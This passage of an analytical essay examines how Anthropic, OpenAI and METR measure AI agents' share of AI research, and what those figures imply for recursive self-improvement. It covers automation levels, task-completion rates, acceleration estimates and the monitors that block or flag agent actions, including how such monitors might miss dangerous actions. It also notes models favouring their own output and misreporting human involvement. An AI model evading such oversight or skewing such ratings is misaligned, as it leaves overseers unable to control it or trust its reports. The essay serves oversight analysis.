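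This arrangement is much better at revealing poorly chosen questions from Anthropic than errors in Claude's answers. Anthropic admits that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. The Stanford team found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, which is close to the 70% of planning decisions that people made in the June study. The agreement is encouraging, but Claude made the judgements in both studies. METR's project overlaps most with Anthropic's work on Claude Code, but it concerns how much time agents save, and METR has so far released only early results.

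## How much AI research AI does: measures from inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published measures of how much of their own research their agents do. If an AI could develop its successor without people, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement, progress might become too fast for anyone to supervise.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power. The first of these is the closest anyone has come to using an autonomy framework as a working measure.

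### Anthropic's automation levels

The levels come from Epoch AI, which had split AI research into six phases and more than sixty tasks. It modelled the list on O*NET, the standard catalogue economists use to break jobs into tasks. Epoch rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it they thought current AI automated, and called the result a best first attempt.

Anthropic adopted the levels but wrote its own list of tasks, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news account of the post. At the lowest level, AI plays no part. At the next two, it assists and then collaborates. At level 4 it leads, doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. At level 5 it works without human involvement.

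To apply the levels, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories, some nested inside others, including 378 at the most specific tier. Claude then investigated how each kind of task was done and how much of it AI did, and a separate Claude model assigned each kind a level.

In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at the level of collaboration or above, and none of the work that Anthropic measured was rated fully autonomous. The ratings apply to kinds of task, so an individual job may still have run from start to finish without anyone stepping in.

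The share of task types that Claude leads measures exercised autonomy, and unlike the length of a turn, it doesn't change when the model gets faster. But because it depends on a cut-off, it can rise sharply when Claude does only slightly more of the work. Suppose "leading" means doing more than half the work, and Claude leads none of 100 equally important types of task. If its part in 26 of them rises from 45% to 55% and the rest stay the same, the share it leads goes from zero to 26%, although Claude does only 2.6 percentage points more of the work overall.

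Claude's share can also rise through new work, without Claude taking over anything people led. If people still led everything they led in February, and Claude led 35 hours of new work for every 100 hours of theirs, it would lead 26% of the total. Researchers probably run more experiments when running them suddenly takes less effort, so some of the rise may have come from new work.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The mid-2027 projection extends a rise that has already begun, but the later one is much more speculative because the fully autonomous share was still zero in August.

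### Claude as the rater

Anthropic had previously relied on a staff survey. In May, METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people answer such questions with poorly calibrated guesses. Ratings based on work records avoid some of these problems.

The Claude that investigates a task and the Claude that grades it are likely to share blind spots, so the second is a weak check on the first. The records may also favour Claude, because an agent leaves a log of every command, while a researcher who solves a problem on the walk home may leave one line in Slack. Another reason for caution is that the models in Epoch AI's office test preferred their own output to better human work.

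The error could also go the other way. In Anthropic's study of its API, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. A constant error in either direction would distort the trend less than the level, but the error may change as agents do more of the work, because they also write more of the records that Claude reads.

People could check this by rating a random sample of tasks from the same records without seeing Claude's answers. The sample should include tasks from February, because checking August alone can't show whether the rise is real. The researchers who did the work could then say what the records left out.

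### Oversight of the agents

Anthropic's companion measure covers two monitoring systems. One checks an agent's actions before they happen and can block or change them. In August, it made more than a billion decisions and blocked the action in about one in 47,000. The other examines what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person.

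A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. If the monitor blocks 21,000 decisions in a billion and raises no false alarms, it catches every dangerous decision if there are 21,000 of them, but only about a fifth if there are 100,000. Anthropic could find out which explanation is right by having agents attempt known dangerous actions and counting how many get through. METR's October review found the company's monitoring weaker than public evidence suggested, which is a reason to want that figure.

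The human share of this oversight is also small, at about one flagged transcript in 2,000. Researchers presumably check some of their own agents' work too, but the monitoring figures don't show how closely. Publishing a blocking rate for each automation level would help a regulator see whether agents that lead a task try more dangerous actions than agents that collaborate on one.

For the third measure, Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety. It considers the estimate conservative because it excludes work that advances both safety and capability. It also points out that safety research often needs less computing power.

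### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

OpenAI measures whether agents finish the tasks researchers give them. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% unaided in October, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) specifies that these were tasks researchers had chosen to delegate to agents.

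The results varied too widely by type of work for a single average to describe them well. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding (code for running a trained model).

OpenAI had explained its method in September in an earlier post in the same series, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An agentic AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would take, and kept only those whose true result it could determine. It left out any chart point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

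If the November figures come from the same method, they exclude work whose success is hard to establish, such as choosing a research direction. METR's older task suite also leaned towards work whose success is easy to establish. The doubts about Claude's ratings also apply to the AI classifier, although a passing test or a crashed training run is firmer evidence than a judgement about who led.

Some of the 54% of tasks that agents didn't complete unaided succeeded with human help. In the six months before the September post, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI said in the same post that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can fit that description even if it finishes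 fewer than half of much shorter tasks alone, because people can help it.

Some of the improvement since March may come from a change in the mix of tasks. If agents succeed at 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of coding jobs, their overall success rate is 46% when monitoring makes up 39% of the total. Raising that share to 60% would lift the overall rate to 57% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI saw notable growth in monitoring and technical help between January and August, but it also saw researchers delegate higher-level work more often, which would tend to lower the success rate. Separate trends for each type of work would show how much the agents had improved.

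The measure has an advantage over turn length and benchmark scores because it records whether real work succeeded and whether anyone had to help. But it still depends on the researcher, since interrupting an agent that was about to succeed on its own makes the task count as an assisted success.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Neither company's figures show whether research as a whole is going faster. METR tried to find out in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they had about 15 interviews and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage.

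METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Estimate of growth since October 2025 | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
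| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

Assessing how much AI helps with research thus depends heavily on capability benchmarks, which METR says are increasingly saturated. Lewis objects that the steps on such indexes are not equal in size, and this objection applies fully to the claim of "twice as fast". Outsiders also lack some of the data. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise steady pace, and that adding unreleased models makes the acceleration much clearer.

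METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this figure substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the pace of progress doubled, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and progress without AI's help would have run at about 1.2 times its old rate.

Suppose the 26% of work that Claude leads represents hours, and that Claude does all of it instantly while everything else goes at its old speed. The work would then take 74% as long, so research would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. If METR's estimate is about right, much of the gain must come from work on which people and Claude collaborate. The share of work that AI leads is therefore a poor guide to the pace of research. It could also overstate the gain if, as OpenAI expects, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers'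 effort and become the bottlenecks.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". This is consistent with Anthropic's report of no fully autonomous work and gives the rating some outside support, though part of the evidence came from Anthropic's own staff.

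Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying this material could speed up other developers. That reason is credible, but the redactions leave readers dependent on METR's judgement. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

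METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that most public information about AI and its risks has come from the AI companies themselves. METR's assessment is an improvement on that, but METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

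### How close Anthropic was to a factor of two

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The company said in its public August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version of the report, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

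When the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, an estimate of 1.97 can't be distinguished from the threshold of 2, but a yes-or-no threshold forces the company to pick a side. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said it looked as if they had. Publishing the estimate with its range would have told readers more than saying whether it was above or below 2.

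### Internal tasks and benchmark horizons

Naam set the laboratories' data on real work against time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. The comparison uses an 80% success rate. Working backwards from the published ratios gives approximately these horizons:

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon on internal work | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Extrapolated horizon of the same model | 6.6 hours (33 times as long) | 6.2 hours (41 times) |
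| Extrapolated horizon of the best model on 1 September | 26.7 hours (133 times) | 26.7 hours (177 times) |

The last row exaggerates the gap because it compares one model's work with another model's benchmark results. Using the same model for both reduces the ratio by about three-quarters. The extrapolated horizons are estimates, converted into hours from scores on Epoch's index, for task lengths at which METR's older suite had stopped giving reliable results.

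An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. The invented agent described earlier has a slope of 0.6 per doubling, a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours. Suppose that 19% of its requests at work go unfinished for other reasons, such as a missing password or a researcher who changes the plan. To complete 80% of all requests, the agent would have to complete nearly 99% of the rest, which it could do only on tasks of up to about six minutes. Its 80% horizon would shrink 32-fold, although its skill would be the same. If 20% of requests went unfinished this way, it would have no 80% horizon at all. Naam replies to a related objection about impossible tasks.

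This could explain most of the ratio, but OpenAI's 46% still suggests a large gap. With the same slope, a model with an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours should complete about 89% of tasks that take around three hours. If 19% of requests were bound to go unfinished, that would fall to about 72%, compared with the 46% that OpenAI's agents completed unaided.

The two figures still measure different things. A benchmark horizon measures what a model can do unaided, while OpenAI's figure also reflects how much autonomy the model exercises in practice, because it depends on how researchers phrase their requests and when they step in. OpenAI's time estimates may also assume a person who knows the project, whereas METR timed newcomers, which would make OpenAI's horizon look shorter.

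Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. The figures for two-to-four-hour tasks suggest faster growth. In METR's formula, each doubling of the horizon adds β to the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The success rate rose from 23% to 46% in the seven months from March to October, which adds 1.05, or 1.75 doublings if β is 0.6. That is one doubling every four months, close to the pace of METR's chart, assuming that the slope and the mix of tasks stayed the same. Still, agents may have improved quickly on tasks they used to fail while remaining unreliable on short ones, and an 80% horizon would mostly reflect their unreliability on short tasks.

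Naam is therefore right that extrapolated horizons poorly predict what agents will finish on their own inside a laboratory. The ratio of 133 is a poor estimate of how far benchmarks exaggerate ability. The internal figures are more useful to an employer who needs work done reliably without supervision, while the benchmarks are more useful to someone worried about what a model could do with many attempts and a clear target.

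### Using the same categories elsewhere

Another laboratory could apply Anthropic's levels to its own records, since the levels don't depend on Claude or on any particular kind of model. The results would not be comparable yet. OpenAI and Anthropic have borrowed different parts of Epoch AI's work. OpenAI used the six phases, which run from deciding what to work on to communicating results, and counted how much text its agents produced in each. Anthropic used the levels with its own task list.

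The share of research that a laboratory reports as led by AI depends on how it weights different tasks. In OpenAI's count, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its agents' output. A laboratory that weights tasks by volume of text could therefore report that AI leads most of its research while people still make every important choice. The reported share would be lower for the same work if each kind of task had equal weight.

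Anthropic calls its measures a prototype and acknowledges that comparisons between laboratories lack a common method and independent checks. Agreeing on a task list and weights would solve part of the problem. The laboratories would also need a common rater, because a Claude model and an OpenAI model may rate the same task differently, one as collaborating and the other as leading. Both models and human raters could rate the same few hundred anonymised tasks to show how far their standards differ.

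For now, outsiders can't recalculate Anthropic's 26% or OpenAI's 46%, because the work records are private. Naam complains that Anthropic has published less detail than OpenAI, and that Google is starting to follow OpenAI's example. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, but this access depends on the company's continued agreement. During METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, one of the three subjects it had proposed to inform the public about.

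Embedded evaluators could start with the automation levels. They could draw their own sample of tasks, have people rate the level of each one, and publish the share of tasks at each level with the rate of disagreement. These figures would reveal much less about how to train a model than the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, so the company would have less reason to withhold them.
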